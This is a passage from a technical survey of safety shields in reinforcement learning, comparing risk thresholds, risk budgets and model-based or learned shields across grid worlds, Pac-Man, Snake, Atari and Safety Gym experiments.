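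$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}_h(s,a) \le \min_{a'} \text{risk}_h(s,a')$$

where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 permits only the safest actions, and a value of 0 permits everything. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has a move. The table compares this rule with an absolute threshold in three states.

| Lowest risk in the state | Highest risk permitted, $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 | Highest risk permitted, $\delta$ = 0.5 |
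|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 (safest action only) | 0.8 |

The relative rule is strictest in states that offer an action without risk, where the shield blocks every risky action, however small the risk. The original small grid world always offers a risk-free action, so a relative shield with any $\delta$ above 0 would match the worst-case shield. The rule is lenient in very dangerous states, and in the last row it lets the agent double an already high risk.

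Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering $\delta$ temporarily if the agent stops making progress. By their formula, this has no effect in a state with a risk-free action unless $\delta$ drops to 0, which makes the shield block nothing. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested four models in which an agent could avoid all risk, and the relative shield never allowed a risky choice in any of them. They also tested an additive version, which permits risks up to a fixed margin above the lowest.

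### How small risks add up

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole game. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a four-step game. At each step the agent chooses between action A, which is safe, and action B, which causes an accident with probability 0.1. The designer wants the probability of an accident in the whole game to be at most 0.1.

A shield with a threshold of 0.1 permits B at the first step, because the agent could choose A from then on and the total would be exactly 0.1. If the agent survives, the shield repeats the calculation from the new state and permits B again. An agent that chooses B all four times has an accident with probability

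$$1 - 0.9^4 = 0.344$$

The gap widens in longer games. If every action carries an immediate risk of 0.01, the total risk over 100 steps is 0.63. The shield doesn't force the agent to take these risks, but the agent has a reason to take them if risky moves earn a reward.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can break the safety rule with high probability even though each choice passed the check. They considered calculating each choice's risk assuming that the agent would make the worst possible choices afterwards. This would give a guarantee, but it could restrict the agent too much or leave it with no permitted action.

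### Counting the risks already taken

Another solution is a permissive policy, which permits sets of actions and takes past risks into account. In the four-step game, it would permit B once and block it afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues object that such policies are conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict the agent because of risks that did no harm. But the designer's limit covers all games, including those that have already ended in an accident. If the agent chooses B at the first step in 1,000 games, about 100 end in an accident, which reaches the limit, so any further risk in the other 900 would exceed it.

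There is also no single best way to count the risk. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into the left or the right room. Each room has a safe door and a fatal one, and the limit on the total probability of an accident is 0.5. An agent that takes the fatal door in only one of the rooms stays within the limit. If the shield permits both fatal doors, an agent that takes the fatal door in whichever room it enters is certain to have an accident. If the shield blocks either fatal door, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit. The shield observes only the agent's current room, so it has no information about what the agent would have done in the other one.

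Heck and colleagues used an example of this kind to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are games in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave every acceptable agent alone. Worst-case shields can do both because their limit is 0. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues had already noted in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020) that a designer who wants permissive policies for a probabilistic limit may need several of them, and that computing them takes longer than computing the risks.

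Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have the agent decide how to distribute its risk. They add a risk budget to the state, and this budget starts at the limit for the whole game. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to every state that could come next. The average of these budgets, weighted by each state's probability, must not exceed the current budget. Each state must receive at least its lowest achievable risk, so a state in which an accident has occurred always receives a budget of 1.

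In the four-step game, the agent starts with a risk budget of 0.1. If it chooses B, the possible accident uses $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, so if the agent survives, it has no budget left and must choose A for the rest of the game. If it chooses A first, it keeps the full 0.1. In the two-room game, the agent must divide its budget between the rooms before the coin toss.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that the total risk stays within the limit both during and after training, provided the model's safety-relevant probabilities are correct. They also proved that the best policy under this scheme comes close to the best policy that meets the limit. However, the agent has to learn how to use its allowed risk as well as how to play. The limit also applies to each game separately, so a limit of 0.1 allows about 100 accidents in 1,000 training games.

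Heck and colleagues keep the decision in the shield. Their shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. A program then goes through a log of the agent's choices and adds each one to the permitted set if even the worst agent the expanded set allows would stay within the risk limit. Another version needs no log and adds to the permitted set between games. The table shows results for a drone on a 13×8 grid. The drone's policy ignored safety, and without a shield it crashed with probability 0.24.

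| Limit for the whole game | Choices allowed by worst-case shield | Additive shield: crash probability | Additive shield: choices allowed | Shield built from log: crash probability | Shield built from log: choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21% | 0.001 | 21% | 0.010 | 22% |
| 0.05 | 21% | 0.001 | 21% | 0.050 | 26% |
| 0.20 | 21% | 0.240 | 100% | 0.200 | 66% |

At a limit of 0.2, the additive shield blocked nothing and the drone exceeded the limit. The shield built from the log met every limit exactly, but at the two stricter ones it allowed only slightly more than the worst-case shield. Counting risks was practical on these small models, where the new shields handled at least 700 decisions per second and used up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory, compared with less than 15 for the simpler ones. Heck and colleagues tested fixed policies, so their results don't show how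 such a shield affects learning.

### Pac-Man with learned ghosts

The 2020 experiments by Jansen and colleagues do show how a shield affects learning, though their shield used a relative threshold and no budget. In Pac-Man, the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts try to catch it. It earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught it.

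The shield needed a model of how ghosts move, so the researchers observed ghosts in small mazes and counted how often they took each turn, given Pac-Man's rough direction and distance. For example, if a ghost went north in 30 of 40 observations when Pac-Man was far to the north, the model would give that turn a probability of 0.75. The researchers could then use the same model in larger mazes.

The risks were harder to compute. A full model of the largest maze has about $10^{50}$ states because it records whether each dot is still there. Leaving out the dots, which don't affect safety, reduces the number to about $10^{12}$. This was still too many to process at once, so the program computed the risks separately for each decision. It looked ten steps ahead, ignored ghosts too far away to arrive in that time, and calculated the risk from each ghost on its own. The short horizon also limited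 how much errors in the ghost model could accumulate.

The agent used approximate Q-learning, which estimates values from a few features of the state. Its features were the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away. The table shows averages over 300 training episodes.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
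|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 584 s | −359.6 | 535.3 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17×6 | 2 | 1,072 s | −195.6 | 253.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17×10 | 3 | 3,681 s | −220.8 | −40.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 27×25 | 4 | 19,941 s | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Computing the largest shield took almost six hours on a single processor core, although several cores could share the work. Each risk calculation took a fraction of a second, but the largest maze needed 269,426 of them.

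A game ends only when the agent clears the maze or a ghost catches it, so every game that the agent doesn't win is a violation. With one ghost, the shield cut violations from 96 to 16 percent of games. With three ghosts, it cut them only from 99 to 93 percent, and with four, every game still ended in a violation. The score with four ghosts rose because the shield delayed the agent's capture. An average of 340 points after the 500-point penalty means that the agent collected more than 90 dots per game. The shield failed as a safety measure in the largest maze, although it would appear to work well there if judged only by the score.

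Jansen and colleagues also tested shielding in a warehouse where forklift trucks could collide. They shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. With eight shielded crossings, the share of successful runs rose from 0.16 to 0.71, and shielding more crossings made little difference. A designer who knows where accidents happen can therefore save much of the computing time by shielding only those places.

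### Caught between two ghosts

Jansen and colleagues attribute the poor results with three or four ghosts to the ten-step horizon, which they say is too short to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded before it can finish the game. Treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed. They did not test this, and it is inferred here from how they combined the risks.

If the risks from two ghosts are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the inclusion-exclusion principle gives the combined risk as

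$$r_1 + r_2 - r_1 r_2$$

This is correct if Pac-Man follows the same route in both calculations and the ghosts move independently. But each risk is the lowest Pac-Man can achieve against that ghost alone, and the safest responses to the two ghosts may conflict. Suppose Pac-Man is in a long corridor with no side exits, with a ghost approaching from each end. Pac-Man can escape the western ghost by running east and the eastern ghost by running west. Each risk is 0, so the calculated combined risk is also 0, even though Pac-Man can't escape both ghosts.

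If the ghosts move independently, a combined figure of this kind can be too low but never too high. The error is largest when ghosts close in from different sides, which is more likely with more ghosts. The published results can't separate this error from the effect of the short horizon. A shield computed for both ghosts together in the two-ghost maze would show how much the error matters.

### Snake and shields computed during play

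A precomputed shield covers many situations that the agent never meets. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) avoided this by computing the shield during the game. They used a two-player version of Snake in which each snake has to eat all the apples of its own colour before the other snake finishes, or cut it off.

A snake can turn only at crossings. While it travels along a corridor, the program calculates the risk of each exit from the next crossing, allowing for everything the other snake might do in the meantime. If the other snake turns before then, the program can update the result. The state includes the bodies of both snakes, so the number of possible positions is enormous, but only a few can occur in the next few moves.

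On one of the game's maps, each of 200 test calculations with a horizon of up to 17 steps took less than a second. At 20 steps the slowest took about three seconds, and at nearly 30 the average was over ten seconds. The time grows exponentially with the horizon because each further crossing multiplies the possible positions. There is also no guaranteed maximum time, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only where the agent can wait for the result. In a game that requires a decision at every step, there would be almost no time for the calculation.

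With a horizon of 15, the shielded agent lost no training games through collisions. After training, it won 96 out of 100 games with the shield still on, while an agent trained and tested without a shield won 54. This comparison favors the shield because the agent's only input was the distance to the next apple, so the unshielded agent could not have learned to avoid the other snake.

In a later, more informative experiment in the same paper, Könighofer and colleagues trained DQN agents for 270,000 steps with the whole map, including both snakes, as input. The rewards encouraged the agents to cut off the other snake, which meant taking risks. Some shielded agents also received a penalty of 100 for every action the shield blocked. The table shows wins in 1,000 test games. The shield used in testing had an absolute threshold of 0.01.

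| Training | Wins without shield in testing | Wins with shield in testing |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Threshold 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Threshold 0.01, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Threshold 0.5, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. But all the agents, including the one that had trained without the shield, had nearly the same results when tested with it. When the researchers removed the shield, the agents that had trained with it did worse than the one that had not, much like the masked agents in Craftax. The penalties only partly closed this gap.

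A second agent earned most of its reward from apples. Among the versions that received penalties, the one with the stricter threshold of 0.01 earned slightly less in training than the one with 0.5. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the stricter shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight chance of a collision, which gave its opponent time to finish first.

### Choosing the threshold

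In their 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues tested shields with thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 on the drone that delivers a package in gusty wind. The shields looked 20 steps ahead. In each cell, the wind had a 5 percent chance of pushing the drone off course.

Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes, but the agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and reached a higher reward than both the unshielded agent and the one with a threshold of 0. The zero-risk shield forced the drone to fly around a building. The other two shields let it fly between the buildings, only slightly farther from the walls than the unshielded drone.

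With a threshold of 0.03, the shield blocks any move in which a single gust could cause a crash, because such a crash has a probability of 0.05. It still permits moves that lead to a crash only after several gusts. This excludes the worst routes and leaves most of the good ones.

A restricted agent earned more than the unshielded one, even though the unshielded agent could have flown the same route. The unshielded agent's lower reward therefore reflects what it had learned so far, and it might have caught up with more training or better exploration. The zero-risk agent could not have caught up, because its shield permanently blocked the shorter route.

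TempestPy, a Python library that Pranger and Könighofer released in 2026, makes it easier to try several thresholds. The designer supplies a model of the game and a safety rule, and the library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. It stores these risks, so the designer can change the threshold without recomputing them. The library supports both pre-shields and post-shields. For a post-shield, the designer also chooses the backup action, which could be a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the permitted action with the highest Q-value.

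Earlier users had to write their own code to connect the shield to a learning algorithm. But outside the library's own grid worlds, the designer must still write the model and a function that matches each observation to one of the model's states. Mistakes in either could make the computed risks wrong.

Pranger and Könighofer demonstrated the tool on the slippery path beside lava where the unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training. The agent slipped sideways with a probability of 0.1, and the shields had thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. They calculated the risk of reaching the lava over an unlimited number of steps. Both shields kept the agent at a distance from the lava that depended on the threshold. Averaged over five runs, the shielded agents reached a high reward early in training and had few violations. The test did not include a threshold of 0, so it can't show whether allowing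 some risk increased the reward, as it did for the drone.

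## Shields built from a simulator or a learned model

Atari games come without a usable model. The rules are hard to extract from the cartridge's code, and the 128 bytes of memory that hold the state could in principle take about $10^{308}$ values, too many to work backwards through. The designer has an emulator, a program that runs the game. For other tasks, the designer may have only the agent's record of what happened. Researchers have built shields from both emulators and such records, usually by looking a limited number of steps ahead.

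### Searching ahead in the emulator

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2021) uses the emulator as the model. Before each move, the shield simulates the agent's preferred action and plays on for $H$ steps with the agent's own policy. If this reaches no unsafe state, the agent makes the move. Otherwise, the shield goes back and tries other sequences. An action passes if at least one $H$-step sequence starting with it avoids every unsafe state, and the shield executes the passing action that the agent ranks highest. If no action passes, the agent takes its original preferred action.

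One safe sequence is enough because the games are deterministic, so repeating it gives the same result. Researchers often add randomness by having the emulator repeat the previous action with 25 percent probability. A single safe sequence would then be much weaker evidence of safety. Giacobbe and colleagues instead varied only the start of each game, letting it run for a different number of steps before the agent took over.

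With all 18 joystick actions and a horizon of five steps, the shield might have to try 1.9 million sequences for one move. It usually tries far fewer, because unsafe states are rare and the agent's own plan is often safe.

The shield also has to recognise unsafe states. Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety rules for about 30 games and detected violations from the life counter, the score or particular pixels. In Assault, for example, the player's gun overheats if it fires too often, which they detected from the heat bar on the screen. They called a rule shallow if the agent could always have avoided a violation by acting differently in the last ten frames, as is the case for the overheating rule.

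They first tested seven trained agents without a shield, using 30 starting positions per rule. The agents came from five well-known algorithms, including DQN. Only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and rule had no violations in any of the 30 games. Of the 43 rules, 24 were broken at least once by every agent, and only four were never broken. Agents that scored higher also tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69. Some of the rules are very demanding, though, such as one that counts every throw in Bowling that is not a strike as a violation.

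Giacobbe and colleagues then added a shield with a five-step horizon to two of the trained agents, DQN and a relative of it called IQN. Both agents then followed all the shallow rules in every game. But with or without the shield, DQN broke 26 of the 43 rules in every game, and IQN broke 21. The shield raised scores only slightly. The researchers suggest that this is why ordinary training doesn't prevent the violations, since avoiding them earns the agent almost nothing. Because the agents were not retrained with the shield, these 2021 results don't show how shielding affects learning speed.

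### A fatal move that looks safe

In Bowling, a five-step search can't prevent a ball from missing every pin, because the ball left the player's hand hundreds of frames earlier. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates the problem with a robot and a conveyor belt that leads into a vat of acid. Suppose the belt is four cells long and carries the robot one cell per step, and the robot can't get off. The table shows how a shield that looks three steps ahead handles this case.

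| Robot's position | Steps until it reaches the acid | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the belt, about to step on | 5 | Permits the move |
| First cell of the belt | 4 | Finds nothing unsafe |
| Second cell of the belt | 3 | Finds no safe action |

The shield permits the fatal move and detects the danger two steps later, when the robot can no longer escape. A five-step search would have blocked the move. The designer must know in advance how long an accident can take to unfold, and each extra step of search multiplies the worst-case number of action sequences by the number of actions.

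Looking ahead can also help choose the backup action. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the shield intervenes if an action would prove unsafe within the next $N$ steps. It then simulates the game and picks the action with the best result. The simulation can use an existing simulator or a model that the agent learned during training.

### Imagining the future with a world model

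A shield that uses a learned model doesn't need an emulator that can be rewound. Goodall and Belardinelli used DreamerV2, an agent that trains its own world model, which is a neural network that compresses each screen into a short code and predicts the next code, the reward and whether the game will end. DreamerV2 improves its policy entirely on play simulated by this model. The shield needs only one extra piece of information, a label for each state the agent visits that marks whether the state breaks the safety rule. Goodall and Belardinelli took these labels from the work of Giacobbe and colleagues.

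The method works as follows:

1. The world model learns to predict a cost for each state, which is zero if the state obeys the rule and a fixed positive number if it doesn't.
2. Two policies train on imagined play. The task policy maximises reward, and the backup policy minimises cost and ignores reward.
3. Two more networks, called safety critics, estimate the future cost if the task policy stays in control. The program uses the lower estimate, since overestimates would make the shield too cautious.
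4. In the real game, the task policy proposes an action and the world model imagines 512 continuations of 15 steps each. The critics' estimates cover what comes after that, which extends the horizon to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play.
5. If at least 99 percent of the continuations look safe, the agent executes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses.
6. The result goes into the replay buffer, and all the networks continue training.

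The designers would accept a 10 percent probability of a violation within the horizon. They set the threshold at 99 percent instead of 90 to allow for an error of up to 9 percentage points in the estimate.

This probability is calculated for an agent that keeps following the task policy after the action, whereas probabilistic shields define an action's risk for an agent that acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield may therefore block a move that the backup policy could easily have recovered from, only because the task policy would have taken an unsafe action later.

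The safety critics help with slow accidents, such as the conveyor belt carrying the robot into the acid, but only after the robot has fallen in a few times. They can then rate the belt itself as highly unsafe, so even a short look-ahead will detect the danger.

The table shows the results of training for 40 million frames.

| Game | Best score without shield | Best score with shield | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
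|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 34,753 | 57,504 | 11,726 | 8,579 |
| Seaquest | 11,400 | 7,040 | 15,697 | 4,889 |

Violations fell by 27 percent in Assault and by 69 percent in Seaquest. However, Goodall and Belardinelli ran each agent with only one random seed, and they describe the results as preliminary. Each best score comes from a single episode, so luck could account for much of the difference in either game. The violation counts are somewhat more reliable because they cover many episodes. A shield computed with a correct model would have allowed no violations, but this one relies on a world model, a cost predictor and a backup policy that are all still poor early in training.

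### Larger tests and the effect of model errors

Later the same year, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) switched to the newer DreamerV3 and ran tests on five games in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They added a version of DreamerV3 that adjusts a penalty for violations during training. They again ran each agent once, for 40 million frames.

| Game | Best score without shield | Best score with shield | Violations without shield | Violations with penalty | Violations with shield |
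|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 14,738 | 44,467 | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | 24 | 24 | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 2,369 | 2,367 | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 97,000 | 117,200 | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 4,860 | 145,550 | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shielded agent had the fewest violations of the three in every game, with reductions from plain DreamerV3 ranging from 21 percent in Enduro to 97 percent in Kung-Fu Master. In Enduro, though, Rainbow, a different unshielded agent, had only 108,000 violations. In Seaquest, the shield lowered the best score by 38 percent in the first experiment and raised it thirtyfold in the second. The world model and the rule about surfacing had changed between the experiments, but with one run each, neither figure is good evidence about how shielding affects the score.

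Goodall and Belardinelli also worked out how accurate the world model has to be. With a perfect model, 328 imagined continuations would be enough to estimate the probability of a violation to within 0.09 with 99 percent confidence. If the model is wrong, extra continuations only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. They proved that the estimate stays within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, given enough continuations, if the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most

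$$\frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

in every state, where $n$ is the horizon. For an error of 0.09 over 30 steps, that is 0.003 per step.

This is a strict requirement. If the agent counts how often each result follows each action, and each of its four actions has four possible results, their formula requires it to try every action about 11 million times in every state to be 95 percent sure of this accuracy. That is a worst-case figure, and they note that the accuracy may matter only in states relevant to safety. They also concede that there are few guarantees early in training, because the agent has to learn every part of the shield from scratch.

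*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) is a follow-up with five runs per method, which gives a better idea of how much shielding reduces reward. It used Safety Gym, where simulated robots drive to a goal past hazards and see only camera images. At first, the return varied widely between episodes. The researchers suspected that the two policies were working against each other: the task policy headed straight through a hazard, the backup policy braked, and the robot never went around. They therefore subtracted predicted costs from the returns used to train the task policy. They compared the shielded agent with DreamerV3 using the adjustable penalty and no shield.

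| Task | Return with penalty only | Return with shield | Violations with penalty only | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 19.2 | 17.3 | 24,996 | 9,354 |
| PointGoal2 | 15.8 | 10.6 | 52,157 | 29,720 |
| CarGoal1 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 28,639 | 11,423 |

The shield cut violations by 43 to 63 percent, well beyond the variation between runs, but the return grew more slowly. The final returns differ clearly only in PointGoal2, since the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap in the other two tasks. Obeying the rules mostly helped the agent score in the Atari games, but in Safety Gym the quickest route often leads through a hazard.

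The researchers also extended training on PointGoal1 from 1 million to 10 million frames, and the shielded agent's learning then appeared to become unstable. Two other versions remained more stable. Besides subtracting costs, these versions shrink the reward part of the update when imagined play looks unsafe.

### The data that a shield keeps out of reach

A shield learned from experience needs data about dangerous situations, but its purpose is to keep the agent out of them. Suppose that in the small grid world the opponent almost never moves down, and the shield must estimate this from counts kept separately for each action in each state. Before the agent has ever stepped in below the opponent, the probability of a collision could be anything up to 1, so a cautious shield blocks the step, just as it would block one known to be deadly. The agent then never takes the step, the count for it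 stays at zero, and the shield goes on blocking a nearly harmless move forever.

A less cautious shield can use the observed frequency directly as its risk estimate, but this leads to violations. If an action causes a collision with probability 0.05, there is a 60 percent chance that none of the first ten attempts will cause one. The shield would then estimate the risk as zero.

Sharing data between similar states can solve part of the problem. Jansen and colleagues did this for Pac-Man by modeling the ghosts from observations in small mazes and using the same model in large ones. Otherwise, the dangerous experience has to come either from a simulator, where accidents do no harm, or from the agent's own violations.

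### Collecting the dangerous data in a simulator

Westley and Rens (2025), in *A Two-Phase Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Finding the Safe Policy Space*, separate learning about safety from learning the task. Their method, ViGIS, first finds out which actions are acceptable in each state. An ordinary learning algorithm then chooses among those actions. Each safety constraint $c_i$ has a tolerance $p_i$, and the method scores an action by its average excess over the tolerances:

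$$V(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\{0,\ P(c_i \mid s,a) - p_i\}$$

For example, a taxi company might tolerate a 0.1 probability of entering a high-crime area and a 0.5 probability of entering a storm. If a turn has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 respectively, its score is (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1. The action is acceptable if its score is at most a threshold $\beta$.

Averaging over the constraints makes any threshold above zero risky. With four constraints and no tolerance for violating any of them, an action that is certain to lead off a cliff scores only 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 would allow it.

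One version, ViGIS-P, calculates the scores from known transition probabilities and considers only the next step. The other, ViGIS-L, doesn't need these probabilities. It learns the scores in a simulator, using a form of Q-learning that minimises violations instead of maximising reward, so it also accounts for later violations. The agent has to commit violations in the simulator to learn from them. Neither version guarantees safety over a whole game.

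In the taxi game, played on a 10×10 grid, the taxi moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The hazards are cliffs, crime, potholes and storms. With all four hazards and a threshold of zero, ViGIS-P had 0.71 violations per trial and ViGIS-L had 0.20, averaged over 30 runs. A cautious form of Q-learning that gives weight to the worst outcomes had about 1.51. Ordinary Q-learning had more violations than either version of ViGIS, but it earned far more reward than the two ViGIS versions and the cautious form. The ViGIS-L figures appear to exclude violations in the simulator.

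All of ViGIS-P's violations happened in two cells where even the safest move had a 10 percent chance of causing a violation. A one-step check doesn't stop the taxi from entering such a cell. ViGIS-L probably did better because its scores also reflect what can happen later. Westley and Rens eliminated the violations by having the taxi stop whenever no action was acceptable, but a real taxi that did this would need to be rescued.

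In the bank-robber game, the agent has to take money from a vault and get out while a guard wanders at random. Both versions of ViGIS avoided the guard in every episode and earned a high reward by the end of training. This game is easier to shield than the taxi game because the robber's moves never fail. A third test used neural networks instead of tables on a version of CartPole in which the cart also had to stay near the centre. Even with a threshold of zero, ViGIS-L had 5.65 violations per trial, compared with 7.92 for the unshielded baseline.

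*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, June 2026) offers a guarantee that ViGIS lacks. The method tries every action in every state of a simulator between 10 and 20,000 times and uses the results to calculate a range for each transition probability. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within these ranges. The table shows how slowly the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range falls for a single outcome that never occurs.

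| Attempts, all without a collision | Observed frequency | Upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0037 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.00018 |

The actual ranges must be wider, because the 95 percent confidence applies to all transitions in the game at once. The designer must also know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability any transition can have. Otherwise, no number of attempts could rule out a rare accident.

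If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the chance of breaking the rule stays within the designer's limit from the first training episode onwards. The shield gives the agent a risk budget, as does the 2025 method of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall.

The tests used two versions each of Pac-Man, a grid world with bombs, and a media-streaming task. The robust shields kept to the limit in all six, but with few samples they were so cautious that the agent earned less reward. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the ranges too wide for any shield to meet the limit. With more samples, the reward approached that of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. Agents with shields based on observed frequencies often earned a high reward but frequently exceeded the limit with small and medium samples. Errors in the estimated probabilities are the likely cause,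 since the two kinds of shield were otherwise much alike. The evidence is limited because the tests used only three random seeds and evaluations of 15 episodes, where a single violation changes the result by almost 7 percentage points.

### Collecting it during play

Without a simulator, the agent has to learn the transition probabilities in the real environment. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, the shield starts with a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities. It counts transitions as the agent trains and recalculates the risks every 1,000 episodes, with a threshold of 0.05 and a horizon of 100 steps.

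The shield can handle uncertainty about risk in two ways. Suppose an action's risk, estimated from the data, is between 10 and 30 percent, and the designer allows 20 percent. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and permits it. A robust shield can block actions that would provide the data it needs, so 5 percent of the time the agent takes a random action, which may be a blocked one. This removes any guarantee of safety during training. When the researchers restricted random actions to the permitted set, the agent stopped discovering better routes in two of the five games.

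The clearest results come from two of the games, with 100 runs of each setting. In the crossroads game, one road is safe, and another gives a higher reward but is risky. In the gravity game, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. The table shows the final policies.

| Game | Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | None | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Crossroads | Adaptive, robust | 5.12 | 0.0% |
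| Gravity | None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Gravity | Adaptive, robust | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Gravity | Computed from true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

In the gravity game, the adaptive shield was about as safe as the one with the true probabilities, but the agent earned less than half as much reward. Learning was also less smooth. In three of the games, including this one, the reward dropped temporarily after a shield update because the agent had different actions to choose from.

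A robust shield isn't always safer than an optimistic one. In a game about avoiding another aircraft, the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often. This narrowed the ranges for that route, so it looked safer than alternatives the agent had hardly tried, and the robust shield then kept the agent on it. An optimistic shield gave the agent more freedom to find a better route.

The horizon mattered as much here as on the conveyor belt. In the crossroads game, the shield let the agent take the risky road at every horizon up to 75 steps, and 40.1 percent of episodes ended badly. At 100 steps, the shield blocked that road. In the gravity game, lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe episodes from 47.1 to 1.5 percent, but the reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

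### One method for different amounts of knowledge

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), published in October, revises their earlier approach to work with or without a model. The shield now checks whether the backup policy could keep the agent safe after the proposed action. It no longer assumes that the task policy will stay in control, so it can permit a risky action if the agent could still recover. The set of permitted actions grows as the backup policy improves.

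The method has three modes for games small enough to store in tables.

| Mode | Source of the risk estimates | When the safety guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | From the first episode |
| Model-based | Counts of what followed each action | Once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough, with high probability |
| Model-free | A table of risks learned directly from experience | Once learning has converged |

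All three assume that an action's danger becomes apparent within a known number of steps. The designer can increase this number until the agent is safe enough, but in the two modes that learn from experience, the designer finds out that the number is too low only after the agent has had accidents.

When the shield rejects an action, the learning update gives that action a value of 0. This stops the agent from repeatedly proposing a move that earned high rewards before the shield learned to block it. The proof requires that no reward is negative, so 0 is the lowest possible value. In a game with a penalty for each step, such as the small grid world, allowed moves can have values below 0, so the agent could keep proposing the blocked move. The same can happen when the update changes only the executed action's value.

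In tests on small games with ten random seeds, the learned modes reached the required level of safety in almost all cases, and most of the exceptions were in larger games. These results cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they don't include early violations. The exact mode also earned higher returns than the 2025 method in which the agent distributes a risk budget itself, with 26.3 versus 19.0 in a grid world with bombs and 0.995 versus 0.966 in a small version of Pac-Man. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference to the many extra choices the agent has to learn because of the budget.

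They also returned to Seaquest with DreamerV3, this time with five random seeds. One rule required the submarine to avoid hits, keep enough oxygen and surface only with a diver on board. Even the unconstrained agent rarely broke this rule, because the rule largely describes good play. A second rule gave the submarine 30 steps to surface after picking up a diver. Under both rules, the agent with the new shield earned more reward than their 2023 method and the penalty-based agent, with a low rate of violations.

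## How the effects of a constraint are measured

A shield can raise an agent's return even if the agent has learned nothing. In CartPole, for example, the agent earns 1 for every step that the pole stays up, for at most 200 steps. If a policy has a fixed probability $p$ of dropping the pole at each step, the average number of steps in an episode is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{200}}{p}$$

For $p$ = 0.05, the average episode lasts 20 steps. If a shield prevents nine out of ten of these failures, $p$ drops to 0.005 and the average episode lasts 127 steps. The return is six times higher even though the policy is the same.

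The shielded agent also takes more training steps per episode. In this example, 100 episodes contain about 2,000 steps without the shield and 12,700 with it, so a learning curve plotted against episodes favours the shield. Politowicz and colleagues measured CartPole training in episodes, which probably explains part of their shield's advantage. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* by training every agent for 500,000 steps. In games that give a negative reward for each step, longer episodes can lower the return rather than raise it.

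To find out what the agent itself has learned, experimenters have to test it with the shield off. Testing a random agent with the shield on also helps, because it shows how much return the shield produces without any learning. In the Snake experiment, the agent trained without a shield won about as often as the others when all of them were tested with a shield.

### Scores taken from a learning curve

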